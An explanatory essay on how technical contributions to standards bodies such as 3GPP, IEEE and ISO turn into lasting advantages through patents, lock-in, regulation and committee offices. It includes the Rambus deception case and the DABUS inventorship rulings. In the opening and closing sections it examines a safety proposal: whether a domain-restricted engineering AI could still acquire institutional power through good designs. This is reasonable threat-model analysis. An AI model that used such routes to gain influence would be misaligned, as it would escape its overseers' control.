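# Standard-essential patents and standards committees: how technical contributions can bring institutional power

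## Standards bodies, patents and the question about technical AI

A standard is a published technical specification that many parties follow so that their products work together or meet a common level. A phone from one maker can connect to a mast from another because both makers followed the same documents, which specify even the order of the bits in a message. Standards bodies, such as the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), develop and publish these documents. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), which publishes the Wi-Fi standards, is part of a worldwide society of engineers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers subjects from screw threads to management systems and shares its procedures with the IEC, its electrical counterpart.

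The staff of these bodies write little of the technical content. Most of it comes from engineers at firms, universities and public agencies, who submit contributions, which are documents that propose text or a design to a committee. Many of these engineers work for companies that also hold patents. A patent is a time-limited right, granted by a state, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Patents and standards conflict because a standard works only if everyone does the same thing, and a patent entitles its owner to forbid others from doing it. A standard-essential patent (SEP) is one that anyone who implements the standard without a licence necessarily infringes. Owners promise to license such patents on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms, which some bodies call RAND.

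### One technique through 3GPP

Mobile networks offer the most detailed example of how a technical idea becomes an obligation. Their specifications come from 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies. According to the UK Telecoms Innovation Network (UKTIN), it dates to 1998, when ETSI joined with other regional and national bodies to write a single specification for third-generation mobile. 3GPP has since specified 4G and 5G and agreed a roadmap to 6G. Its working groups draft the details, and a few Technical Specification Groups (TSGs) above them make the final decisions at plenary meetings.

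Suppose an engineer at a member firm finds a better way for a phone to measure the radio channel. A base station regularly sends known signals, called pilots. The phone compares the pilots it receives with the ones that were sent to work out how the path through the air has distorted the rest of the transmission. Pilots take up room that could carry data, and the engineer's new pattern gives the same accuracy with half as many. If, for illustration, pilots filled 10 per cent of the transmission before, they now fill 5, and the room for data grows from 90 to 95 per cent, a gain of about 5.6 per cent. The firm has to get the pattern into the specification because phones built for the old pattern couldn't use the new one correctly.

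The process would probably begin with a study item. *Work Items and Study Items*, a chapter of an online guide to 3GPP's working methods, describes this as an initial study, typically of feasibility, which ends in a Technical Report and may consider commercial as well as technical factors. Rival firms would submit their own patterns and simulations. If the results are good, one or more work items can follow, and these authorise people to start writing. The firm, alone or with others, fills in a description sheet with a precise scope and schedule, and must show that four member organisations are willing to take an active part. A working group may refine the sheet, but no substantial work may start until the responsible TSG has decided. So the engineer needs other organisations to commit people before the specification can change. On 4 August 2026, the guide's database held 5,532 documents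 describing new study items and 11,595 describing new work items, but these figures don't show how many projects were approved.

Each work item also has a rapporteur, a modest role that the group fills from its regular attendees and the supporting companies. The rapporteur follows and reports on progress across every group involved, keeps the item's description sheet current and says when the work is finished. A small improvement can go through the working group to the plenary without a description sheet if it affects few documents and fits within one cycle of plenary meetings.

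Because the pilot pattern alters an existing specification, the firm must propose it in a change request. Once a TSG has approved a specification, it comes under change control, and 3GPP accepts technical changes to it only through such requests. According to 3GPP's *Change Requests*, each one consists of a cover sheet explaining why the change is needed, attached to the affected parts of the specification with every alteration in tracked changes. Any member organisation may submit one. In the working group, somebody objects that the new pattern would cause problems in older phones, so the firm revises its request. The group then merges it with a similar request from another member. When nobody sustains an objection to sending the result up to the TSG, the group records it as "agreed".

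3GPP's list of statuses also includes "endorsed", which means that the group considers a request technically correct, but that there may be other solutions, which may go to the plenary in parallel. 3GPP's records thus already distinguish between judging a design correct and choosing it.

Once agreed, a request goes to the plenary on behalf of the working group rather than the firm that wrote it. The TSG should accept or reject it whole, so each request should cover a single topic. If the new pattern would make other specifications inconsistent, 3GPP expects the originators to prepare matching requests for them, so even a small idea can require work in several groups. "Approved" again means that nobody sustained an objection, this time to putting the change into the text. 3GPP's support team then edits the specification and issues a new version.

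That version belongs to a release, a dated set of specifications that manufacturers can build to. Even in a release, the specifications have no legal standing of their own, as 3GPP's *Generations of Mobile Standards* explains. Once 3GPP has frozen the release, its partner bodies, including ETSI in Europe, transpose the specifications into their own series and publish them. The label on an ETSI document shows who adopted it. According to ETSI, the responsible technical body adopts a Technical Specification, while an ETSI Standard or a European Standard needs a weighted vote of the membership.

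The firm has probably applied for a patent on the pattern in the meantime. According to ETSI's *Intellectual Property Rights (IPRs)*, a member that knows it holds a patent that might be essential must inform ETSI's Director General in a timely fashion, while the proposal or standard is still being developed. This declaration doesn't prove that the patent is essential. ETSI then requests an irrevocable written undertaking to license on FRAND terms. It leaves the specific terms to the companies, which must not discuss such commercial matters within ETSI.

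### The same idea in IEEE and ISO

If the pilot pattern were meant for Wi-Fi, the engineer would go to IEEE, where the first step is a Project Authorization Request. Each family of projects is supervised by a standards committee. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, the committee must submit the request within six months of first deciding to start, and the Standards Board must approve it. The project then has four years, unless the Board extends it. A working group writes the draft, which takes between six months and more than three years, and the ballot that follows takes between six months and more than a year (IEEE SA, 2022).

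IEEE differs from 3GPP mainly in its ballot. It puts the finished draft to a separate balloting group, formed by open invitation and made up of individuals or organisations, depending on the project. The group is closed to newcomers once voting starts. Each voter declares an interest, such as producer or user, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. Some or all of the working group's members must consider every comment and give reasons for any they don't accept as written. They must also send unresolved objections to all the voters, who may change their votes in response. A review committee, RevCom, then examines the file for the Standards Board. An engineer who has persuaded the working group may therefore still have to persuade voters from outside it.

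IEEE also restricts discussion of patents in working-group meetings. Participants may not discuss whether a patent is essential or valid, or specific licence terms. They may compare the relative costs of two technical approaches, including the costs of potentially essential patents.

ISO's members are national bodies, one for each country, so individual engineers and firms cannot file proposals directly. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure, in a new edition with an effective date of 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). A national body may propose a new standard, as may another committee, certain liaison organisations and a few offices within ISO. The proposer nominates a project leader and should make every effort to supply a first working draft. This gives a prepared proposer a considerable advantage, because the others begin by commenting on its text. The committee's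 participating countries then vote on the proposal, and enough of them must also promise to provide experts.

Those experts turn the working draft into a committee draft in a working group, to which every ISO project must now be assigned. The national bodies then comment on the committee draft, normally for eight weeks, and there may be further rounds of comment. The committee's chair judges when there is consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points and does not require unanimity. All national bodies then have twelve weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. If it passes without technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes with changes, it needs a further vote, either on a final draft or on a revised enquiry draft. A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although this limit can be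 extended once by up to a year.

In their rules, ISO and IEC sound more reluctant than ETSI to accept patented technology in standards. They allow a standard to require the use of a patented item "in exceptional situations", where technical reasons justify it. One of ETSI's two stated aims is to encourage owners to submit their most innovative technologies and to let them earn a fair reward. In practice, the requirements are much the same. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a proposer must report any relevant patent rights it knows of and ask the holder to state that it is willing to negotiate licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

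### What "institutional power" may mean

Suppose the pilot pattern succeeds and every new phone uses it. Institutional power is a lasting ability to change what an organisation or its members do, through rights, offices, votes or dependence. Whether the firm now has any depends on which of several gains we mean, and it may get some without the others.

Influence over the text is the most obvious kind of power. Manufacturers who have never heard of the engineer now build their radios the engineer's way. The effect lasts, because anyone who wants the pattern out of the specification has to raise a change request and get it past the same test of sustained objection. Even when a TSG stops a work item halfway, the changes it has already approved under that item stay in the specifications until somebody writes requests to remove them. But the engineer can't go on using this influence. The engineer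 can't amend the pattern at will, and once the working group has agreed the request, it goes forward as the group's own.

A firm whose text is in the specification also needs a patent to gain bargaining power over the text's users. Without one, it has nothing to license. If another company owns a patent that covers the pattern in the text, that company gains the bargaining power, even if it has never sent anyone to a meeting. Firms use this power in licence negotiations and in court, largely outside the standards body, and the FRAND promise limits it.

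Standing inside the body consists of votes, offices such as chair or rapporteur, and a reputation that makes other delegates listen to an objection. An office can matter because, under the ISO/IEC rules, the committee's leadership alone assesses whether consensus exists. This includes deciding whether an objection comes from an important enough part of the interests concerned to count as sustained opposition. A chair makes that judgement on every draft that comes before the committee, even if they own no patents and have never proposed a design. Of the three, standing gives the most influence over texts that have not yet been written.

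A successful contribution can add to all of these. The engineer whose pattern worked is a natural candidate for the next rapporteur's post, and a rapporteur is well placed to see where the next technique will be needed. The written procedures don't guarantee such links, and how strong they are is an empirical question.

### The question

Some AI safety proposals would restrict an AI system to engineering. Its developers would train it on technical data and give it only technical inputs and tasks, in the hope that a system without information about people and organisations cannot manoeuvre among them. Such a domain-restricted system has no institutional model, meaning that it does not choose its outputs using information about how an organisation makes decisions. It could not pick the committee most likely to approve a proposal, or time a proposal to suit an ally, because it has no representation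 of committees or allies.

Standards work is an awkward case for that hope, because standards bodies grant lasting advantages on the strength of technical documents, which a restricted system might write well. Suppose that such a system, rather than the engineer, had found the pilot pattern by searching through channel measurements with a simulator, aiming only for accuracy per pilot. The firm's staff would have done everything else, including lining up the supporting organisations, merging the request with the rival's, filing the patent and sending the notice to ETSI. Phones around the world would still use a design the system produced, and the firm could still charge for it. Would good designs bring the system power even if its only aim was accuracy?

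Part of the difficulty is the phrase "bring the system". In the route just described, the member of 3GPP is the firm, the patent's owner is whoever holds title to it, and the rapporteur is a person from a supporting company. The system holds none of these positions, so one can accept that its designs would have influence and still doubt that any of the power is its own. A separate doubt is whether the designs would have influence without people who understand the committee. Designs may get into standards only when such people carry them there, in which case the institutional model is still needed, but the staff have it instead of the system. Evidence about how committees choose between proposals bears on this second doubt. The first depends on who holds the rights and offices, and on whether the system's later outputs depend in any way on what its earlier ones achieved.

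## How a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid

A phone maker isn't obliged to build in the new pilot pattern, even after 3GPP has put it into a release. ETSI and IEEE can't fine a firm for ignoring their documents, and the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade defines a standard as a document "with which compliance is not mandatory". But a phone that didn't support the pattern would misread the radio channel on every network that used it, so no operator would want to sell one. Most standards that firms can't avoid are formally voluntary, but other people's equipment, laws or contracts make them hard to refuse.

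### Compatibility with what others use

Many products become more valuable to each user as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models how firms compete when their products have this effect. In the simplest version, a user's benefit from a design is a + b·n, where a is the design's value to someone who uses it alone, n is the number of other users, and b is the value each of them adds.

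In an example with 101 users, each user has 100 others to consider. An old design has a = 10, a new and better one has a = 15, and b is 0.1 for both. A user's benefit then depends on which design the other 100 use.

| Where the other 100 users are | Benefit from the old design | Benefit from the new design |
|---|---|---|
| All on the old design | 20 | 15 |
| 75 on the old, 25 on the new | 17.5 | 17.5 |
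| All on the new design | 10 | 25 |

If everyone uses the old design, each user gets a benefit of 20. A user who switches alone gets only 15, so nobody switches, although each would get 25 if they all switched together. Once more than 25 of the others have switched, each remaining user gains by following. When fewer than 25 have switched, the old design's lead of more than 50 users outweighs the new design's advantage of 5.

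In a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur added the order in which buyers arrive. Suppose half of all buyers value design X at 15 and design Y at 10, the other half value X at 10 and Y at 15, and they arrive in random order. At first each buys the design they prefer, and the lead shifts like a tally of coin tosses. Eventually one design gets more than 50 users ahead. After that, even buyers who prefer the other design choose the leader, so the lead can only grow. Arthur wrote in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that an economy can become locked in to a path that is not necessarily efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily change.

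Buyers also look ahead, so the n that matters is often the number of users they expect. A committee can change this expectation before anyone has bought anything. When 3GPP freezes a release, every manufacturer learns what the others are likely to build, so they can all switch together, as the 101 users could not. Phones that work with both the old and new generations of networks make the switch even easier. A standards committee is therefore one of the few ways to escape lock-in, and lock-in then protects the design it chooses just as it protected the previous one.

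Converters also weaken lock-in. If a converter let users of the new design exchange data with 60 of the 100 people on the old one, the first person to switch would get 15 + 6 = 21, and so would switch. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility for this reason, while firms with small networks tend to want it.

### Whether the keyboard is a real case

These models show that a worse design can survive, but not that it often does. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David put forward in 1985. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. The research institute IIASA, which published Arthur's working paper, still describes QWERTY as neither the most efficient nor the most practical layout.

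The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute both the example and the theory. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was poor. They questioned the independence of a wartime US Navy trial that favoured Dvorak, and cited a 1956 government test in which typists retrained on Dvorak did no better than QWERTY typists given extra practice. If Dvorak is not much better, QWERTY's survival needs no special explanation.

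Their theoretical objection is that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects. In the example above, the first 25 people to move each lose between 5 and 0.2 when they move, for a total of 65. A firm that owned the new design could cover those losses and recover the money later, since the 101 users together end up 505 better off. This works only if somebody owns the new design and can charge for it, as a patent holder can.

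The critics seem to be right about the keyboard, but typing is a poor test for radio standards because a typist can switch to Dvorak without anyone's agreement and still produce the same letters. Railways are a closer parallel. *Path Dependence*, a survey from the economic-history site EH.net, points out that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. A phone likewise needs a network built to match. The protection that a standard gives a technique can be valuable to its contributor even if the technique is just as good as its rivals or slightly better. A rival design that arrives two years later still has to beat it by more than the value of everything already built. The same switching costs matter again when a patent owner and a manufacturer bargain over royalties.

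### Reference in trade law and EU law

Governments often refer to a standard instead of writing the technical detail themselves. The IETF develops the internet's protocols. Its documents are not laws, but many regulatory frameworks refer to them or rely on them, according to *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a post from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry of internet addresses. If a law names a dated edition, later revisions have no legal effect until somebody amends the law. When a law gives no date, the committee can change what the law requires by revising the standard.

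When a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to use it, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for their technical regulations (compulsory rules about products). A government may depart from the standard only if it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate objective, for instance because of the country's climate or geography, or a fundamental technological problem.

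Peru used Article 2.4 against the EU in *EC – Sardines* (2002). The EU had reserved the name "preserved sardines" for a single species, found mainly in European waters. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations' food-standards body, allowed traders to sell other species as sardines if they qualified the name, for example with the country of origin. The WTO's Appellate Body required Peru to prove that the Codex standard was an effective and appropriate means to the EU's aims, found that Peru had done so, and ruled against the EU. A voluntary standard had therefore limited what the EU could legislate. However, Article 2.4 binds governments rather than firms, and it does not require a country to regulate a subject it has not already regulated. In *US – Tuna II* (2012), the Appellate Body also held that a standard counts as international only if the body that issued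 it is open to all WTO members on equal terms.

The EU makes the most systematic use of standards in law. Its product legislation sets "essential requirements" in general terms, such as that a toy must not endanger a child's health. Under Regulation 1025/2012, the European Commission can then ask ETSI, CEN or CENELEC, the three recognised European standards bodies, for a harmonised standard that specifies limits and tests. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume it satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. The single market relies on more than 3,600 such standards, according to a Commission text on file with the Danish parliament's EU committee (Europaudvalget, 2025).

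A manufacturer may ignore a harmonised standard, but it must then prove by other means that its product is lawful. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which takes full effect in December 2027, shows how burdensome this can be. In August 2026 ETSI released final drafts of 17 standards under the Act, for products such as network devices and smart appliances. Only the Act's own requirements are compulsory, so Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026) goes too far in describing these as standards that vendors "will have to meet". For one class of important products, however, a manufacturer may assess its own product only if it fully applies harmonised standards. Otherwise it must bring in an outside assessor, so many firms will treat the standards as an obligation. The first European standard supporting the Act came out on 18 November 2026, according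 to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### Free access, and the reform that is still pending

Standards bodies hold copyright in harmonised standards and sell them, so people had to pay to read texts with legal effects. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel released by jewellery and similar items. The Commission refused, to protect commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice set aside that judgment and annulled the refusal on 5 March 2024 in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (C-588/21 P). It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects and that people must be able to read the law that applies to them,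 so there was an overriding public interest in disclosure.

The judgment did not make harmonised standards compulsory in general or abolish copyright in them, but it threatened an important source of money. *Is it really all about the money*, a commentary on the case, points out that the European bodies rely on sales to finance their work. ISO and IEC, whose texts form the basis of many European standards, sued the Commission in response. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025) records their complaint that the Commission failed to consult them over disclosure. National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* reported that since March 2024 the Commission had received no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts to cite. A standards body can thus withhold its work from use in law, at least for a while. The Commission has responded by planning for more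 "common specifications", technical requirements that it adopts itself where harmonised standards are missing.

The Court extended its reasoning on 21 April 2026, in a Dutch case about filter cigarettes (C-155/24). The EU's Tobacco Products Directive limits cigarette emissions and refers to ISO methods for measuring them. People must have free and effective access to those methods, according to a summary by the compliance firm IBF Solutions. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that the Court had again not ruled on whether copyright exists in the standards.

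In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the new regulation would write the Court's rulings into law by creating repositories where anyone can read the standards developed under EU law. It would also set clearer deadlines, define when the Commission may fall back on common specifications, and allow more use of technical specifications from outside the European system. The Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the plan on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source, and listed slow adaptation to software among the existing regulation's problems. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on the plan.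 SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), in which small-business groups ask for stronger representation, still referred to it as a proposal on 3 December 2026.

If the proposal passes, technical texts will be able to acquire legal effect in more ways. An engineer's design might acquire it through an outside specification, without going before CEN, CENELEC or ETSI.

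### Buyers, certifiers and insurers

Public authorities can buy enough to decide which standard a market adopts. In the example of the 101 users, a ministry that controlled 26 of them could lead the rest to switch by switching its own. EU procurement law limits this power a little. A public buyer that names a standard in a tender must normally add "or equivalent", and must accept a bid that proves equivalence. But the bidder has to supply the proof at its own expense, while competing with firms that only have to show a certificate.

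Certification can bind a firm to a standard that no law requires. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group separate from IEEE, owns the Wi-Fi trade mark and licenses its logo for products that pass its tests. A maker that departs from the standard may be unable to sell its radio under the name shoppers look for, even if the radio works well. Similarly, some large companies buy only from suppliers certified to ISO 9001, ISO's standard for quality management. Contracts then pass the requirement down the supply chain to firms that have no interest in the standard itself.

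Insurers favour standards because they pay when a product or building fails. American fire insurers helped to fund what became Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation founded in 1894 as electric wiring spread. An insurer today may refuse to cover a warehouse, or charge more, if its sprinklers don't follow a recognised standard. In many legal systems a court may also treat a departure from such a standard as evidence of negligence, which gives the insurer another reason to ask for compliance. The owner can still refuse to follow the standard, but may then be unable to get insurance, and therefore a mortgage.

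### Standards that nobody adopted

Publishing a standard does not start this process by itself. In 1996 ETSI published HIPERLAN, a standard for wireless local networks that ran at more than 20 megabits per second. IEEE's first Wi-Fi standard, published a year later, ran at 2 megabits per second. Yet manufacturers made almost no HIPERLAN products, while Wi-Fi spread around the world. In the model's terms, HIPERLAN had a respectable a, but its n stayed close to zero.

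Even government backing may not make a standard hard to avoid. ISO spent years on a family of network protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), and from 1990 the US government required federal agencies to ask for them when they bought network equipment. But the benefit of a network depends on what the people at the other end are running, and by then universities and many of the agencies were already using TCP/IP, the protocols of the internet. The rule covered only purchases, so agencies could buy equipment that supported OSI and keep running TCP/IP on it, and many did. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

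An engineer whose technique went into HIPERLAN had contributed to a published ETSI standard, just like one whose technique went into a successful mobile system. But even if the HIPERLAN engineer's employer held a patent that every HIPERLAN device would infringe, it would have had almost nobody to charge for a licence, because so few companies made the devices.

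## How a patent becomes essential and who can own it

Whether a patent is essential depends on its wording and the wording of the standard, not on how many people use either. The imagined HIPERLAN patent would therefore have been essential despite earning almost nothing. Clause 15 of ETSI's Intellectual Property Rights Policy (2022) defines a patent as essential if "it is not possible on technical (but not commercial) grounds" to make, sell or use equipment that complies with the standard without infringing the patent. The test takes account of normal technical practice and the state of the art at the time of standardisation.

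Suppose the specification lets a base station generate its pilot signals in two ways, and the firm's patent covers the cheaper one. The patent isn't essential, because a maker could comply by using the other method, even though it costs ten times as much and no maker would choose it. If another company has patented the expensive method, both patents count as essential, because a maker can't comply without infringing one of them. ETSI also treats the options in a standard as part of the standard, so a patent can apparently be essential to a feature that makers are free to leave out.

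A patent's scope depends on its claims, the numbered sentences that define what the owner may forbid. A product normally infringes a claim only if it has every feature the claim lists. Suppose the firm's claim lists three features: pilots on every twelfth frequency, a shift of six frequencies from one time slot to the next, and a particular filter that the phone uses to fill in the gaps. The standard fixes the pilots and the shift, because the base station and the phone have to agree on them, but leaves the filter to the phone maker. A phone with a different filter can comply with the standard without infringing, so including the filter in the claim keeps the patent from being essential. The patent may still be valuable if that filter is the best one known.

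An essential patent may also be invalid. Patent offices sometimes grant patents on ideas that were not new, and courts can cancel them. If the firm drops the filter from its claim, the claim becomes broad enough to cover every phone, but it is also more likely that somebody published the same combination earlier. Declaring a patent essential does not establish that it is essential or that it is valid.

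### From application to proof

The firm has to apply for its patent before it contributes the pattern. ETSI treats members' committee submissions as public unless the chair has accepted them as confidential. In Europe, an inventor's own earlier publication can destroy an invention's novelty, while US law gives the inventor a year after publishing to apply. The filing date therefore depends on patent law and the date of the next meeting. Engineers describe the invention with as many variants as they can think of, because the firm can't add new ones to the same application later.

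The firm then needs simulations, allies and revised change requests to get the pattern into the text, and the pattern may change in the process. The working group might settle on a shift of four frequencies instead of six. The firm's patent application may stay pending for years, and during that time the firm can rewrite its claims. The new claims keep the original filing date if the original description supports them. If the engineers wrote that shifts of two to eight frequencies would work, a patent attorney can probably claim a shift of four and leave out the filter. An engineer has to recognise the firm's idea in the revised draft of the standard, and the attorney has to know how much a claim can change.

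Declaring the patent takes mostly legal and administrative knowledge. A 3GPP document lists points in a committee's work that could prompt disclosure, including the formal submission of a technical solution and the first stable draft. The group that drew up the list declined to define "timely" disclosure, because a definition would have changed ETSI's policy.

The firm doesn't have to prove that its patent is essential until a manufacturer disputes it. Engineers and lawyers then prepare a claim chart, which sets each feature of a claim beside the passage of the standard that requires it. If the two sides still disagree, a court may have to decide.

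A system trained only on radio engineering could write much of the original description and suggest variants. It might also help with the claim chart, because the specification and most of the claim are technical text. It would need information from outside engineering to choose the filing date or judge which amendments a patent examiner would accept.

### Patents filed around meetings

Some firms closely follow the committee's calendar when they file patents. Kang and Bekkers (2013), in *Just-in-Time Inventions and the Development of Standards*, compared patent filings with the first 77 meetings of a 3GPP group, held over more than 12 years, and found that filings peaked just before or during the meetings. Their data covered 939 participants and over 14,000 patents.

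*Just-in-time patents and the development of standards* (Kang and Bekkers, 2015) describes a strategy that many companies used in developing the 3G and 4G radio standards. The companies applied for patents "of low technical merit" just before a meeting, then sent the inventors to negotiate the techniques into the standard. Kang and Bekkers warn that such patents may raise prices, make it harder for new firms to enter the market and complicate standards unnecessarily.

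The peak in filings before meetings isn't enough to show opportunism, because a firm with an excellent idea also has to file before contributing it, and will often do so shortly before a meeting. Filings during a meeting are harder to explain this way, since firms normally submit their contributions before it opens. The main evidence for opportunism is the patents' low technical merit, which is harder to measure than a filing date. If the finding is right, a firm can obtain essential patents on modest ideas by having the inventor at the meeting at the right time. An engineering system could supply many modest ideas, but the firm would still need someone to choose the meeting and negotiate there.

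### Why firms declare too many patents

ETSI's rules give owners more reason to declare a doubtful patent than to leave it out. Owners must tell ETSI even about patents that only "might be" essential, and on the declaration form they need only state a present belief that a patent "may be or may become" essential. The accompanying licensing promise applies only to the extent that the patent is essential, so an owner gives up nothing by declaring an irrelevant one.

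Failing to declare a patent can prevent its owner from enforcing it. In *Core Wireless v. Apple* (2018), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that Nokia should have told ETSI about a pending patent application when Nokia made a related proposal in the 1990s. A trial court later refused to let the patent's new owner enforce it against Apple.

Owners often declare patent applications before a patent office has decided which claims to grant. JD Supra's *DISCLOSURES OF ESSENTIAL PATENTS TO SDOs* argues that an application can't be essential under ETSI's definition, because nobody can infringe an application. But ETSI's policy defines intellectual property rights to include applications, and the words "may become" in its declaration form allow for them. By the time the patent is granted, its claims may have narrowed, and the committee may have rewritten the passage of the standard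 that they once matched.

Several studies have tried to count the patents that are really essential. In *3G Cellular Standards and Patents* (2005), David Goodman and Robert Myers reported that experts had reviewed patent families declared for 3G and judged about 21 per cent of them essential. A family is a set of related patents and applications, often for the same invention in different countries. Fairfield Resources International, a consultancy, later put the share at about half for an early batch of 4G patents. In *Truly Standard-Essential Patents?* (2020), Lorenz Brachtendorf, Fabian Gaessler and Dietmar Harhoff measured how closely the wording of patents matched that of standards, and estimated that the share of truly essential patents had generally fallen from one mobile generation to the next.

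These results disagree partly because the studies used different samples and methods, and experts can disagree about a single claim. Still, they are good reason not to measure a firm's contribution by the number of patents it declares. A company that declared 1,000 families, of which 21 per cent were essential, would have 210 essential families, only ten more than a company that declared 400, of which half were essential.

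ETSI's database can also leave out essential patents. Members have no duty to search their own portfolios, and a general declaration can cover every ETSI standard without naming any patents. ETSI displays some patent numbers in purple to warn users that these numbers match nothing in the European Patent Office's database and that nobody has checked them.

### Rambus and the moving claims

The dispute over Rambus shows in unusual detail how a company can shape its patent claims to follow a standard. Rambus designs computer memory and licenses its patents but doesn't manufacture chips. In April 1990 it filed a patent application with 62 pages of description and 150 claims. In February 1992 it joined JEDEC, the standards body for memory chips, which was then working on a standard for synchronous memory (SDRAM).

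The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later reconstructed what happened from Rambus's e-mails and its lawyer's notes. Commissioner Harbour recounted in *In the Matter of Rambus, Inc* (2006) that Rambus executives and their lawyer discussed new patent claims in May 1992. One would cover programmable latency, which lets a computer set how long the memory waits before it delivers data. That summer, JEDEC held a ballot on the same feature and asked members whether they knew of any relevant patents. Rambus mentioned none and voted against the feature on technical grounds.

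In September Richard Crisp, the engineer who represented Rambus at JEDEC, asked the lawyer for claims that would "cause problems with synch DRAM" and agreed to supply a copy of the specification. Rambus filed an amendment on 17 May 1993, a week before JEDEC adopted the SDRAM standard. In 1995, while JEDEC was considering features for the next standard, DDR SDRAM, Crisp advised against alerting members "to a potential problem they can easily work around". Rambus left JEDEC in 1996, and from 1999 it told manufacturers that their chips infringed its patents.

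The FTC unanimously found that Rambus had deceived JEDEC and unlawfully monopolised the markets for four technologies. In its view, if Rambus had made an honest disclosure, JEDEC would have either left out the patented technologies or demanded a promise of reasonable licence terms. The FTC ordered Rambus to charge royalties of no more than 0.25 per cent for SDRAM and 0.5 per cent for DDR SDRAM, and nothing after three years.

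The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set these orders aside in *Rambus Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2008). It noted that the FTC had been unable to decide whether disclosure would have led JEDEC to choose a rival technology or only given it the chance to negotiate better terms for the same technologies. The court assumed that deception would harm competition if it kept a rival technology out of the standard. Losing the chance to negotiate better terms was not enough, because a lawful monopolist that raises its prices by deception does not, for that reason alone, break antitrust law.

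The court also had "serious concerns" about the evidence of deception. JEDEC's written policy mentioned patents and pending patents, but not amendments that a member was still drafting. Both sides agreed that when JEDEC issued the SDRAM standard, Rambus had no pending claim that a compliant chip would necessarily infringe. Even Rambus's engineers could misjudge what its claims covered. One of them, Fred Ware, described the May 1993 amendment as "directed against SDRAMs" but concluded years later that it was narrower than he had thought.

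The D.C. Circuit's objection on competition law was enough to defeat the FTC's case against Rambus, which the FTC dropped in 2009. But the court did not find that Rambus had been open with JEDEC, and the FTC's chronology makes it hard to believe that Rambus's silence was accidental. Rewriting the claims was not in itself improper. US courts had accepted since at least 1988 that an applicant may amend a pending claim to cover a competitor's product if the original description supports it.

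Rambus's position depended on a broad description written in 1990 and a steady supply of JEDEC's drafts, not on persuading the committee. Manufacturers had largely rejected Rambus's own memory design, and Rambus had voted against the feature it was trying to patent. An AI system with no information about JEDEC's members could have compared the drafts with the 1990 description and listed the overlaps. Deciding to keep quiet about the overlaps, and judging how long that was safe, required knowledge of JEDEC's rules and the law.

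### Who owns a machine's invention

Suppose an AI system found the pilot pattern. Patent law gives the first right to an invention to its inventor, or in some countries directly to the inventor's employer. Companies usually own their engineers' inventions through employment law or a contract. An AI system has no legal personality, so it can't own a patent or sign one over to a firm.

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, challenged this rule by filing applications in several countries that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light for attracting attention. The Federal Circuit ruled against him in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), holding that only natural persons can be inventors under US law. A European Patent Office appeal board had reached the same result in 2021. The UK Supreme Court agreed in 2023 and added that owning DABUS did not entitle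 Thaler to patents on what it produced. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention is new.

In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice also required a human inventor, but it let Thaler name himself as the inventor and state that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. A machine's involvement therefore needn't prevent a patent if a human can properly claim to be the inventor.

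How much a human must contribute to an AI-assisted invention is less clear. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its earlier instructions to examiners with *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which treats AI systems as tools comparable to laboratory equipment and applies the ordinary test of "conception" to the people who use them. An inventor must have had "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", and a general goal or research plan is not enough. When several people worked on the invention, examiners also ask whether each made a significant contribution, but they don't count the AI system as a contributor.

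An engineer who told the system to maximise accuracy per pilot and copied out the result seems to have supplied only a goal. One who saw that the proposed pattern would fail at high speed, and worked out a different shift to fix it, has a much better claim to conceiving the revised pattern. Many cases will fall between these two. Under the 2024 US guidance, merely recognising the value of an AI system's output did not necessarily make someone an inventor. The new guidance withdrew that text and put nothing specific in its place.

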